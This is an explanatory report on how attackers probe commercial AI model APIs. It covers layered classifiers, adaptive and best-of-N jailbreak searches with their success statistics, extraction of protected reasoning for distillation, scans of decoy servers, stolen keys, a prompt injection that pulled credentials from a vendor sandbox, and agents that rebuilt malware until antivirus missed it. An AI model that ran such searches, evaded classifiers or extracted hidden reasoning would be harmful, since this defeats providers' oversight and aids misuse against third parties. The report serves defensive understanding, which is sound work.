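# Automated and State-Linked Probing of AI Model APIs

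## What is being probed, by whom, and for what?

A model API is the interface through which a program sends text to a company's AI model and receives its answer. The company that runs the model and sells access to it is the provider; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest. Each message to the API is a request, and a request and its reply together are an exchange. Providers built these interfaces for software, so an account that sends thousands of requests an hour may belong to an ordinary customer with a busy product or to someone testing the service for weak points. Automated probing means using a program or an AI agent to send many varied requests and learn from the replies where a service is weak.

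According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, an agency report from November 2026, OpenAI said it had acted every week that year against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts for unauthorised distillation. This means training another model on the outputs of OpenAI's models against its terms. The count is OpenAI's own, and it doesn't show how many attackers there are because one operator can hold many accounts.

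### The path of a request

A customer opens an account and creates an API key, a secret string of characters that the customer's program attaches to each request. Anyone who has a copy of the key can use it. According to *Your data*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, each OpenAI key belongs to a project within an organisation, and the settings of both apply to requests made with that key.

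From here on, the provider can place safeguards along the route. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from misusing a model, such as training it to refuse some requests or banning accounts. The first safeguard is often a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or replies and flags or blocks certain kinds. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who all work at Anthropic, describe in unusual detail how the company arranges its classifiers. Their older design used one classifier for the request and another that examined only the reply. Testers got around it with replies that looked harmless without the request. The team therefore switched to an "exchange classifier", which checks the request first and then keeps checking the reply, a batch of words at a time, together with the request.

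That is more robust but costs about 50% more to run than the older pair, which matters when every customer's traffic has to pass through it. So the team put a cheaper classifier in front to screen everything, and in their test it sent roughly a tenth of the traffic on to the expensive one. A flag at the first stage leads only to a second look, so many false alarms are acceptable there. In the final version, the first screen is a simple calculation on the numbers that the main model already produces internally as it writes. These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and fraud or hacking needs separate ones.

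If nothing blocks the request, the model processes it but may still refuse, because the provider has trained it to. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers usually hide or summarise these steps. This hidden text is the protected reasoning. The model needs it when the conversation continues, so it has to be kept somewhere. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and gives it to the customer's program, which sends it back with the next request, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI therefore does not have to store it. Anthropic's API returns a "thinking signature", a reference that the API later uses to look up the original reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Customers therefore hold either an encrypted copy of text they are not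 supposed to read or a reference to it.

The reply then goes through an output check, which can hold back text before it reaches the customer. Some checks, like the exchange classifier, run while the model is still writing.

Finally, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer where the law or the protection of its services requires it. The logs can contain requests, replies and classifier results. Customers with OpenAI's approval can have their content left out, which protects confidential business data but leaves investigators with less to review. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw that exemption from particular customers for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. A single exchange seldom reveals a campaign, so investigators have to compare many logged exchanges across accounts and days. Investigators' findings are used in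 the slowest layer, which is action against accounts. Anthropic, for example, can demand proof of identity from users who show signs of reselling access or of working from a country it does not serve, and it bans those who fail to provide it.

Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading US companies monitor for misuse in several layers "with mixed success", and that they have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. A provider that made every layer as strict as possible, treating every busy new account as hostile, would lose customers.

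### Three aims

Some probing is a search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should have withheld. The most valuable kind is the universal jailbreak, which Cunningham and colleagues define as a strategy that consistently gets past safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a field. An attacker who finds one can reuse it without searching again, at least until the provider notices.

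Other probing is meant to extract the model's capabilities, usually by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, which can be chosen to target particular skills, and trains the student to reproduce the answers. The technique itself is legitimate. Developers "routinely distill their own models" into smaller and cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI sells business customers tools for it. Distillation is unauthorised when it uses a provider's model against the provider's terms, and providers call this illicit or adversarial distillation. But Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, whose author helps build the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, calls the use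 of closed APIs for distillation a long-standing grey area. Its examples include Olmo itself and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which distilled from OpenAI. Anthropic defines illicit distillation more narrowly than as a breach of terms, and requires it to be covert and on an industrial scale.

How much the student gains depends partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much computing power is available for training, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body. This is why operators seek large volumes of output. They especially want protected reasoning, which can hold information that the final answer leaves out, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* points out. A student can learn from it how the teacher reached a result as well as what the result was. In a campaign that OpenAI traced back to early July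 2026, the operators extracted this reasoning by manipulating the model into reproducing its own hidden steps, without breaking encryption or getting into a database, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

Some attackers probe for access that someone else pays for. Requests cost money and providers refuse service to some countries, so a working key in another person's name is valuable. Most of this probing happens outside the provider's systems, in places where keys leak, such as published code, mobile apps and badly protected company servers. The attacker only wants to know whether a key works or a server answers.

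In practice the aims overlap, and one operation can involve all three. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes an April 2026 White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that campaigns from China used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking to extract capabilities from American models. In a more specific case, Anthropic says staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu wanted to distil the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, found that its safeguards against cyber misuse spoiled the results, and turned to models whose safeguards they judged weaker. By Anthropic's account, then, safeguards meant to stop hackers also hindered copying, at least for that skill.

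### Attacks on an AI service and attacks with one

Most public reporting on AI and hacking covers people who use an AI service as a tool to attack third parties, such as a ministry or an airline. In an attack on the AI service itself, the target is the provider or a customer whose key the attacker stole. The distinction matters because a rise in one kind of attack is only weak evidence of a change in the other. But the two overlap at the API, since an intruder who wants a model's help must first get access to the model and then get past its safeguards.

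Anthropic reports tracking a group of criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole victims' AI API keys during several break-ins, and an attacker then used one of those keys for about three weeks in operations against other organisations, including a French retail chain. Tracing those requests by the key alone would have led first to the company it was stolen from.

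Access can also come from a reseller. According to Anthropic, a China-based app studio ran more than 20 dating apps full of artificial personas and reached models through transfer stations, which are proxy services that resell access, often to users in countries the provider does not serve. The studio didn't need a jailbreak to get past the safeguards, because its instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play product and no single exchange revealed the deception or the money behind it.

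Safeguards sometimes stop such users. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). The same person had also asked for edits to status reports on other covert operations, which gave OpenAI evidence about the wider effort.

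### Scripts, search programs and agents

The simplest tool for probing is a fixed script, which works through a prepared list, records each reply, and sends the next item regardless of what the last reply was. Anthropic reports that one lab ran a test of over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A fixed script is enough for a test like this, because people can pick out the techniques that worked afterwards.

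An adaptive search program uses each reply to choose the next request. It scores how close each attempt came and keeps the promising variations. Whoever runs it is an adaptive attacker, one who changes method in response to the defence. Such an attacker is much harder to test against because previously blocked inputs are only a starting point. Providers now use these programs on their own systems. OpenAI measured the protection of its GPT-6.2 Astra model with automated adaptive attacks. ITHome's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report, adds that the results pool six attacker models and that the test was black-box, meaning the attackers could not see the system's inner workings.

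An AI agent is a model with a goal and a set of tools that plans its own steps, carries them out and revises the plan based on the results. Unlike a search program, which varies its requests within a form its programmer chose, an agent can abandon that form and write itself a new tool. The best-documented example comes from outside API probing. A group that Anthropic labels GTG-20006 and links to Russian espionage had agents check whether antivirus software detected its malware and, if so, rebuild the malware until it evaded detection. People stepped in mainly to adjust the workflow instructions. An agent could use the same loop of attempt, result and revision against a classifier.

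Ordinary software is easy to mistake for an agent. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes traffic that switched automatically to another access route when a provider blocked the first, which ordinary software can do. The distinction also blurs when an agent decides to write a fixed script and run it.

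### The actors, and what "state-linked" means

Researchers also probe these services, some of them paid by the provider. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack their final system for more than 1,700 hours. Other researchers work independently and report what they find. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, from August 2026, covers tests on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers ran the tests in early July and could not repeat the attacks after the providers had acknowledged their report. OpenAI saw the first activity of the hostile campaign described above in early July as well. Providers may find it hard to tell a careful researcher's requests from a thief's.

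Criminals want free use of a model, help with fraud and intrusion, or keys they can sell. Anthropic also lists commercial spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals among those it has caught misusing its models. Competing companies want a model's capabilities. Anthropic says it has disrupted distillation by seven labs based in China since its first disclosure in February 2026, and the three US agencies name six companies. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and at least one disputes part of the allegations. Moonshot AI denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Intelligence services, police forces, armies and other state bodies may want any of these things.

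An operation is state-linked if public evidence ties it to a state. The state may run the operation with its own personnel, pay others to run it, or knowingly let a private company continue it. The operators may also be affiliated with a state body without acting on its orders. The wording of official claims usually shows which of these relationships the author is prepared to defend. NSA, CISA and FBI write that the Chinese companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They claim that the government probably knew about the activity, but not that it directed or paid for it.

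A state employee's use of a model isn't necessarily a state operation either. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic's model, without telling them. One of those customers, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was uploading surveillance footage and thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi.

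## How does an automated search for weaknesses work, and why does the number of attempts matter?

An automated search repeats the same four steps, whoever runs it. A program proposes an input, sends it to the model, scores the reply and uses the score to choose the next input. The program needs nothing from the provider except the text that any customer gets back.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes a typical set-up. Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models with the access a customer would have. An attacker model writes the inputs, the target model answers them, and a scorer, which can be a third model or the attacker itself, rates how harmful each answer is. Franco's attackers were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with their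 trained refusals removed so that they would not decline to take part. In the simplest adaptive method, the attacker reads the last refusal and rewrites its request. In another, a tree search, it writes several candidates, drops those with low scores and develops the rest. The search ends when the scorer reports a success or the budget runs out.

The score is an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. After the searches, five models from different vendors rejudged every apparent success, and Franco counted only those that at least four of them confirmed. By that standard, 15.5% of the apparent successes held up for one method against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, and 93.8% for another method against Fable 5.1. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, read every flagged answer themselves and found that false alarms had ended some of their searches too early. A scorer that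 is too lenient therefore also hurts the attacker, because the program stops searching when all it has found is a worthless answer.

### What a reply gives away

An attacker can learn from how an attempt fails. If a filter blocks the request, it may never have reached the model, so the next attempt has to get past the filter. A refusal shows that the input reached the model, and often includes the reason for refusing. A partial answer is more useful still, because the scorer can rank it above a flat refusal and the program can build on it.

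In *AutoRISE* (2026), an AI agent revised its own attack strategy over 150 cycles and recorded separately whether each input was blocked, refused or answered. A content filter blocked about 35% of the inputs before they reached the target models, roughly a quarter ended in an explicit refusal, and about 40% produced an actual response. The agent began to treat its two targets differently only after it had collected enough evidence of how each one failed. A single score for how close each attempt came to succeeding would not have provided that evidence.

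An empty reply reveals the least. Opus 4.8 returned some text for 91% of the inputs that Franco compared across all three models, while Fable 5 did so for only 56%. This difference explains most of Fable 5's apparent strength against tree search. Tree search succeeded on 8.5% of harmful goals against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5 when all attempts were counted, but the rates were 10.1% and 9.7% among attempts that received any answer.

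An answer that opens with a refusal can also mislead an automated check. Franco read a sample of successes that all five judges had confirmed. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a defence or an educational framing, and most of these went on to supply what the attacker wanted. A script that only looks for phrases such as "I can't help" would discard those answers.

If every attempt fails in the same way, a program has nothing to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) shows this for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads while doing a task. The experiment trained an attacker model by rewarding it for successful attacks. An attacker that first practised on a weak model, GPT-5-nano, had almost no successes to learn from when it moved to the much stronger GPT-5.6-Terra, and training against Terra produced success rates of only 0.9% and 1.6%. Practising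 on GPT-5.6-Luna prepared an attacker better, because it then occasionally succeeded against Terra.

### From random strings to reasoning models

The early research used a different version of this loop. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used gradients, which are calculations of how a small change to the input would shift the model's output. Calculating them requires the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and providers of closed models do not release those. Inputs found this way also tend to be gibberish, which a filter for improbable text can catch.

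In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), Chao and colleagues replaced the calculation with a second language model that rewrites the request after each reply. This method works through an ordinary API and produces readable text.

Hughes and colleagues then removed the feedback. Their program makes small random changes to the surface of a request and keeps sending new versions until one gets a harmful answer. They tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of them when each was sent once, unaltered. The figure rose to 41% with 100 varied attempts per request and 78% with 10,000. A run with 100 attempts on OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests. These models are now old, but this is still the clearest measurement of the effect of repetition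 alone.

When a reasoning model proposes the inputs, it can plan in a private scratchpad before each message and spread one approach over a whole conversation. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four such models written instructions and let them talk to nine target models without further help. Each attacking model pursued 70 harmful goals against each target in ten-turn conversations, for a total of 25,200 messages to the targets. Three models scored the replies from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. Two of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, so they scored their own answers.

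The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 goals reached the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. The rates for individual targets, with four conversations per goal, were lower, ranging from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o at 61%. The attackers differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the goals against at least one target, and Qwen3 235B on only 13%, partly because it kept revealing its plans to the target or slipped into defending it.

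The attackers' ability to reason may have contributed to their success. When the researchers used DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, as the attacker, four of 900 replies (0.4%) reached the top score, compared with 2.3% to 7.9% in the main experiment, depending on the subject. That gap is large, but one comparison model is thin evidence for a general claim about reasoning. The attackers also relied partly on human skill. They failed when their instructions contained only a brief order, and most of their tactics came from a list that the researchers had written and refined beforehand, which anyone who has it can reuse.

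Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied the attacker's strength more systematically in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They ran more than 600 pairings of attacker and target on 50 harmful requests and counted the best of up to 25 attempts. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. They conclude that attackers of fixed ability, including people, will become less effective against future models, while every better open model endangers the services already in use. Some early Llama models from Meta resisted far better than their scores predicted, so safety training can matter more than general ability.

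Hagendorff and colleagues are gloomier, concluding that better models make earlier models less safe. Both findings can be true if an attack's success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target. In Franco's tests, that gap favoured the target. His attackers had only about 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, yet tree search still succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of 7,826 harmful goals against three models near the current frontier. The newest of the three, Fable 5.1, did worst overall, but Franco used a newer attacker against it than against the other two, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

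The studies count attempts so differently that their percentages mean little side by side without the effort behind them.

| Study | Method | Effort per goal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | random variation, no feedback | up to 10,000 requests | 78% of 159 goals (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | four reasoning models, any of nine targets | 36 conversations of ten turns | 97% of 70 goals |
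| Hagendorff and colleagues | four reasoning models, one target | four conversations of ten turns | 2.9% to 90% of 70 goals |
| Franco | tree search by an open-weight model | one search of up to three rounds | 5.0% to 8.8% of 7,826 goals |
| Franco | fixed templates | six requests, one per template | 0.04% to 0.17% of 46,956 requests |

AI agents have begun to improve the search method itself. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received a library of more than 30 known attack algorithms with their past results, then wrote and tested new ones without human intervention. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safety model from OpenAI, their best attacks succeeded on up to 80% of test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while no existing algorithm exceeded 50%. These algorithms need the target's weights, so nobody can run them directly through a closed API. The experiment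 is still relevant to API probing because an agent that can redesign this kind of search may be able to redesign other kinds.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same chance p and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with chance 1 − p, so all of n attempts fail with chance (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

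A safeguard that fails once in 500 attempts (p = 0.2%) stops 99.8% of attempts. But an attacker has an 18% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts, a 50% chance after 347, and a 95% chance after 1,500.

If the safeguard were four times as good, with p at 0.05%, and the attacker sent 12,000 requests, the chance of at least one success would be about 99.8%, and the attacker could expect six. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses a simple rule to estimate when the first success comes. If k successes are scattered at random among n attempts, the first comes on average at position (n + 1)/(k + 1). With six successes in 12,000 attempts, that is about the 1,714th attempt.

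If a provider halves p, the attacker needs roughly twice as many attempts. In the first example, the number needed for a 50% chance of success rises from 347 to 693. That would discourage someone typing each attempt by hand, but a program can send the extra requests in minutes as long as it has accounts to send them from.

Success rates this small occurred with Franco's fixed templates, which disguise a request in a set way regardless of the model's reply. They succeeded in 80 of 46,956 requests against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and in 17 of 46,956 against Fable 5 (0.04%). Each request combined one of 7,826 goals with one of six templates, and many of those combinations may never work however often someone repeats them. Putting these rates into the formula therefore would not show that an attacker can achieve any given goal after a few thousand requests.

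### Why real attempts are not independent

The simple formula overestimated the program's success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The program succeeded on 41% of the 159 requests after 100 attempts. If all the requests had been equally hard, that would imply a chance of about 0.5% per attempt, and the program would have succeeded on 99.5% of them after 1,000 attempts. Even after 10,000 attempts, it had succeeded on only 78%.

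Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the gap in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They reanalysed the data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and found that each single request does follow the formula, but with its own value of p, and that these values differ enormously. For example, if half the requests have a 1% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 0.001% chance, then after 1,000 attempts nearly all of the first half will have succeeded, but only about 1% of the second half. The overall success rate therefore stays near 50% for a long time. Hughes and colleagues also found that the same requests tend to be hard for different models, so switching models doesn't always help.

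When a few requests are extremely hard, the average success rate over many requests tends to follow a power law, −log(average success rate) ≈ a·n^(−b), where n is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for a given model. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this happens when the number of requests with p near zero follows a particular pattern. Llama 3 8B has no such group of very hard requests, since every request succeeded within the budget, and its success rate rose faster than a power law predicts.

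The exact shape of the curve matters to a provider that runs a few attempts and wants to predict the result of many. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. But their predictions were consistently too low for the models that proved most vulnerable. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that no clean power law exists and that the exponent b grows slowly with the number of attempts. If he is right, a straight extrapolation would make a model look safer than it is, which may explain the low predictions. His five-parameter model, fitted on up to 100 variations of each request, predicted results for 10,000. But he tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and in most experiments he added noise inside the model, which an API customer cannot do. The correction may hold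 for large commercial models, but nobody has shown that yet.

All of this assumes that the attempts differ from one another. Resending the same text mostly tests the randomness of the model's output. In the three models Hughes and colleagues compared, randomly varying the text raised the success rate to between 3.5 and 22 times that of plain resending, with 500 attempts per text request. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends checking any claim about many attempts by counting the distinct replies they produced. If an attacker gets 50 different replies from 1,000 attempts, they have learned far less than the number of attempts suggests.

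In an adaptive search, the attempts depend on one another because each builds on the last, and the successes come early. Franco's scorer recorded 477 successes for tree search against Fable 5. Of these, 247 came in the first round, and by the third round further attempts added little. If the chance of success had been the same in every round, the successes would have been spread much more evenly. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found a similar pattern in a search that allowed up to ten attempts per goal. The search succeeded on all 50 goals against the small open model Qwen3-8B and on 96% against Llama 3.1 70B, and doubling the number of attempts allowed hardly changed either figure. Stronger models took more attempts. After the easy successes, an attacker probably gains more from a new approach than from further rounds of the old one.

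The target can also change during the search. A provider can ban the account or retrain a classifier, so an input that might have worked one day may have no chance the next. Changes can also help the attacker. One-shot persuasion, which rewords a request once and uses no feedback, succeeded on 0.42% of Franco's goals against Fable 5 and on 7.63% against its successor. The test against the successor used a newer attacker, which may explain part of the increase, but a technique that failed against one version may still be worth trying on the next.

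### One success and a technique that keeps working

An input that worked once during a search may not work again. Hughes and colleagues re-sent each of their successful inputs 100 times, and on average the text inputs got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time, ranging from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The paper's introduction gives approximately 20% for successful inputs in general.) With the randomness setting at its lowest, most inputs worked either nearly every time or hardly ever. The researchers found no meaningful link between the changes that worked and the content of the request, so an attacker could learn little from most of these successes about how to get an answer to the next question.

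Even an unreliable technique is useful to an attacker who can repeat it. If an input works 30% of the time, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, by the same formula as before. A technique that also works on other questions is even more useful. When Hughes and colleagues added a reusable jailbreak to their random variation, the number of attempts they needed to succeed on 74% of requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274.

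Anthropic reports that a lab used over 12,000 requests to test ways of extracting Claude's protected reasoning before a larger campaign. The lab was searching for reusable techniques like these. Anthropic says labs used fairly simple instructions at first and developed more techniques as its defences improved. It doesn't name the lab that ran the test or say how many requests succeeded, so outsiders can't work out the success rate. The test is still the clearest public case of an operator testing first and scaling up afterwards.

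Here each technique has its own chance of success, so the chance that all of them fail becomes (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) and so on through the last. For a given average, differences between these chances can only raise the attacker's chance of finding at least one technique that works. If the average is 0.05%, the chance that at least one of 12,000 works is 99.8% or higher, provided that the outcomes are otherwise independent. Differences in difficulty had the opposite effect in the jailbreak experiments because those researchers counted how many separate goals they could reach, and the hard goals held the average down. This lab had one goal and needed only a few ways to reach it.

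However, the outcomes were probably not independent. Many of the techniques may have been variations on a few ideas, and a classifier that recognises one idea can stop hundreds of its variations at once. In that case, the 12,000 requests amounted to far fewer separate chances.

How reliable a technique has to be depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs one forbidden answer can stop at the first success, but a lab training a model needs the technique to work on many different questions. A million requests would yield 300,000 usable outputs at 30% reliability, but only 500 at 0.05%. Since the lab went on to a larger campaign, at least some of its successes were presumably not due to chance.

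The test was small. The largest campaign in Anthropic's report peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and at that rate the test's 12,000 requests would take about six minutes. Anthropic doesn't say whether it noticed the test before the larger campaign began, or how quickly the lab sent the requests.

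## Where do attackers get their accounts, keys and open servers?

An attacker who plans to send thousands of requests can get access to a model through someone else's badly protected server. Some companies run an open-weight model on their own machines. Ollama, a popular free program for this, has no login by default, so one wrong network setting can open it to the whole internet, as Zenity Labs points out. A stranger who finds such a server can use its computing power. Other companies run a proxy, a program that passes requests on to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and attaches the company's API key to each one. A stranger who reaches an open proxy can use a commercial model at the company's expense.

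### Scanning for open servers

Much of the public evidence about this search comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what attackers do. GreyNoise, Pillar Security and Zenity have published counts from theirs. All three sell security products, so they benefit when the threat looks large. Their figures cover only attempts on decoys, so they can't show how many real servers attackers found or used.

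GreyNoise's decoy Ollama servers recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of these in eleven days, starting on 28 December. They tested more than 73 model endpoints, covering every major family, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. An endpoint is the name and address a program uses to reach a particular model. An ordinary Ollama server can't offer GPT-4o or Claude, which supports GreyNoise's view that the operators were looking for misconfigured proxies that used a company's key.

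The test messages were harmless. The most common was "hi", which appeared 32,716 times, followed by a question about the number of states in the US. Others were empty, asked the model what it was, or asked it to count the letter r in "strawberry". Unlike in a jailbreak search, almost any reply was a success, because it showed that the server worked and its wording might reveal which model wrote it. The model might have refused a harmful question, and a classifier or the server's owner might have noticed it, whereas "hi" looks like a developer checking their own installation. GreyNoise also thinks the operators probably wanted to avoid setting off alarms.

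Since the messages revealed so little, GreyNoise judged the operators by their infrastructure. Both addresses had a history of being used to exploit known software flaws, more than 200 in all, so the company concluded that a professional attacker was building a list of targets. It was more lenient about another campaign in the same data, which tried to make servers connect to an outside address and used a public testing service to detect when they did. This is a standard research technique, so GreyNoise thought the operators were "probably" security researchers or bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws. But because of the campaign's scale and a burst of 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas, GreyNoise suspected they were pushing the limits of acceptable research. Neither judgement is certain, because criminals can use the same testing service and hosting companies often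 rent one address to a series of customers.

Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a criminal supply chain behind them. Bots scan the internet for open AI servers, other machines test what the bots have found, and an online marketplace resells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. The evidence that the bots belong to the same operation is mostly that the tests followed public scanning by two to eight hours on average. Cohen and Fogel acknowledge that the marketplace may instead be watching public scan results, in which case it wouldn't need a scanning partner.

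The GreyNoise and Pillar counts may partly cover the same operation, so adding them would be misleading. Their dates overlap, and the address range that Cohen and Fogel advise companies to block includes one of GreyNoise's two addresses, the source of 30,514 sessions. Pillar's total may also include a second campaign. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from what Cohen and Fogel consider a separate group, which was looking for servers that connect AI models to company files and databases.

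In a later count, covering 22 February to 3 June 2026, Zenity's decoys received about 60,000 requests that mainly checked whether a server was working, from 235 addresses, and about 31,000 that read a server's list of models, from roughly 1,000 addresses. Because Zenity counted requests rather than sessions, these figures don't show whether scanning has increased since January. A few machines can also dominate such a count. Two machines together sent about 44,000 requests. One sent "Hi" to eight models exactly 2,619 times each, and the other sent about 23,000 greetings to 31 models while trying 40 different keys.

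Zenity Labs admits that researchers use the same methods, but thinks the volume points to a malicious campaign. It adds that security databases had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. This is weak support, because heavy scanning can get an address flagged whatever the scanner's purpose.

### Stolen keys

Someone with a stolen key that works can use the provider's API directly. Anthropic says criminals constantly search for keys that its customers have exposed by accident. One French-speaking operator, a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. The machines tested the credentials they found and sent the working ones to a Telegram group in real time. They collected credentials for many kinds of service, so a search like this can find AI keys even if it isn't aimed at AI companies.

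According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use it to run their own work at the owner's expense, and leave a trail that leads to the owner. Okta, which sells login security, cites three recent victims of stolen AI access in *Signing in without actually signing in*: an organisation that lost nearly $1 million, an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits, and a software architect who received a $25,000 bill. Some providers now limit the damage by automatically logging affected users out and removing their stored payment cards.

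In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist whom Anthropic labels GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. According to Anthropic, the month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen keys. The activist built a tool that found exposed keys, checked them and switched between the ones that worked, so the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations Anthropic tracked as targets. A provider that looked only for suspicious new accounts would have missed the campaign, because the accounts belonged to real customers.

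Another attacker, GTG-50020, stole keys directly from an AI vendor. This Russian-speaking criminal had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. The vendor had an automated sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests, and the attacker used prompt injection to extract the sandbox's credentials, including the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The attacker's system then automatically switched to those keys while it continued to attack the vendor and other targets, so the vendor paid for part of the attack on itself.

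The attacker then repeated the technique, with small changes, against about thirty AI companies in about four days. The stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says the attacker tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed. It also says that all the stolen keys came from customers and that the attacker never got into Anthropic's own systems. These claims come from the company whose model was the target, but even if they are accurate, a provider can't protect access to its models by securing only its own servers, because vendors and outside evaluators also hold keys.

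Some thieves steal credentials from their own customers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude. It secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, while software it had installed on their computers stole their Anthropic logins. The group then sold the stolen logins to other resellers. According to Anthropic, such resellers use up one stolen key after another and buy replacements from brokers.

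### Transfer stations

Resellers also get access by means other than theft. The largest documented market consists of transfer stations, which mostly serve people in China. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes the trade, based on conversations with people in China and online research. A customer pays the station in yuan and sends it requests. The station forwards each request to Anthropic from one of its own accounts and returns the reply. Anthropic sees the station's location and account, but not the customer's.

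Resellers usually charge 70% to 90% less than Anthropic. Part of the discount comes from free trial credit, reduced rates for companies and universities, and flat-rate subscriptions that many customers share. Some accounts also rely on stolen payment cards, but Qian could not establish how many. Willison (2026), a software developer summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds that some resellers send requests through other companies' unprotected customer support bots. The software resellers use is mostly legitimate and open source, and businesses can use the same programs to spread their requests over several keys.

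A station can also save money by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 resale services and tested three of the popular ones in depth. They checked 24 endpoints by fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers with those of known models, and 11 failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% right through Google's API but about 37% through the three resellers. A failed check doesn't prove that a reseller swapped the model, and the researchers don't extend these results to the other 14 services.

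Swapped models are also a problem for attackers, because someone who searches for jailbreaks through a reseller may be learning the weaknesses of the wrong model. Safety research has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that harmfulness scores measured through resellers could be lower than those from the official API or almost twice as high.

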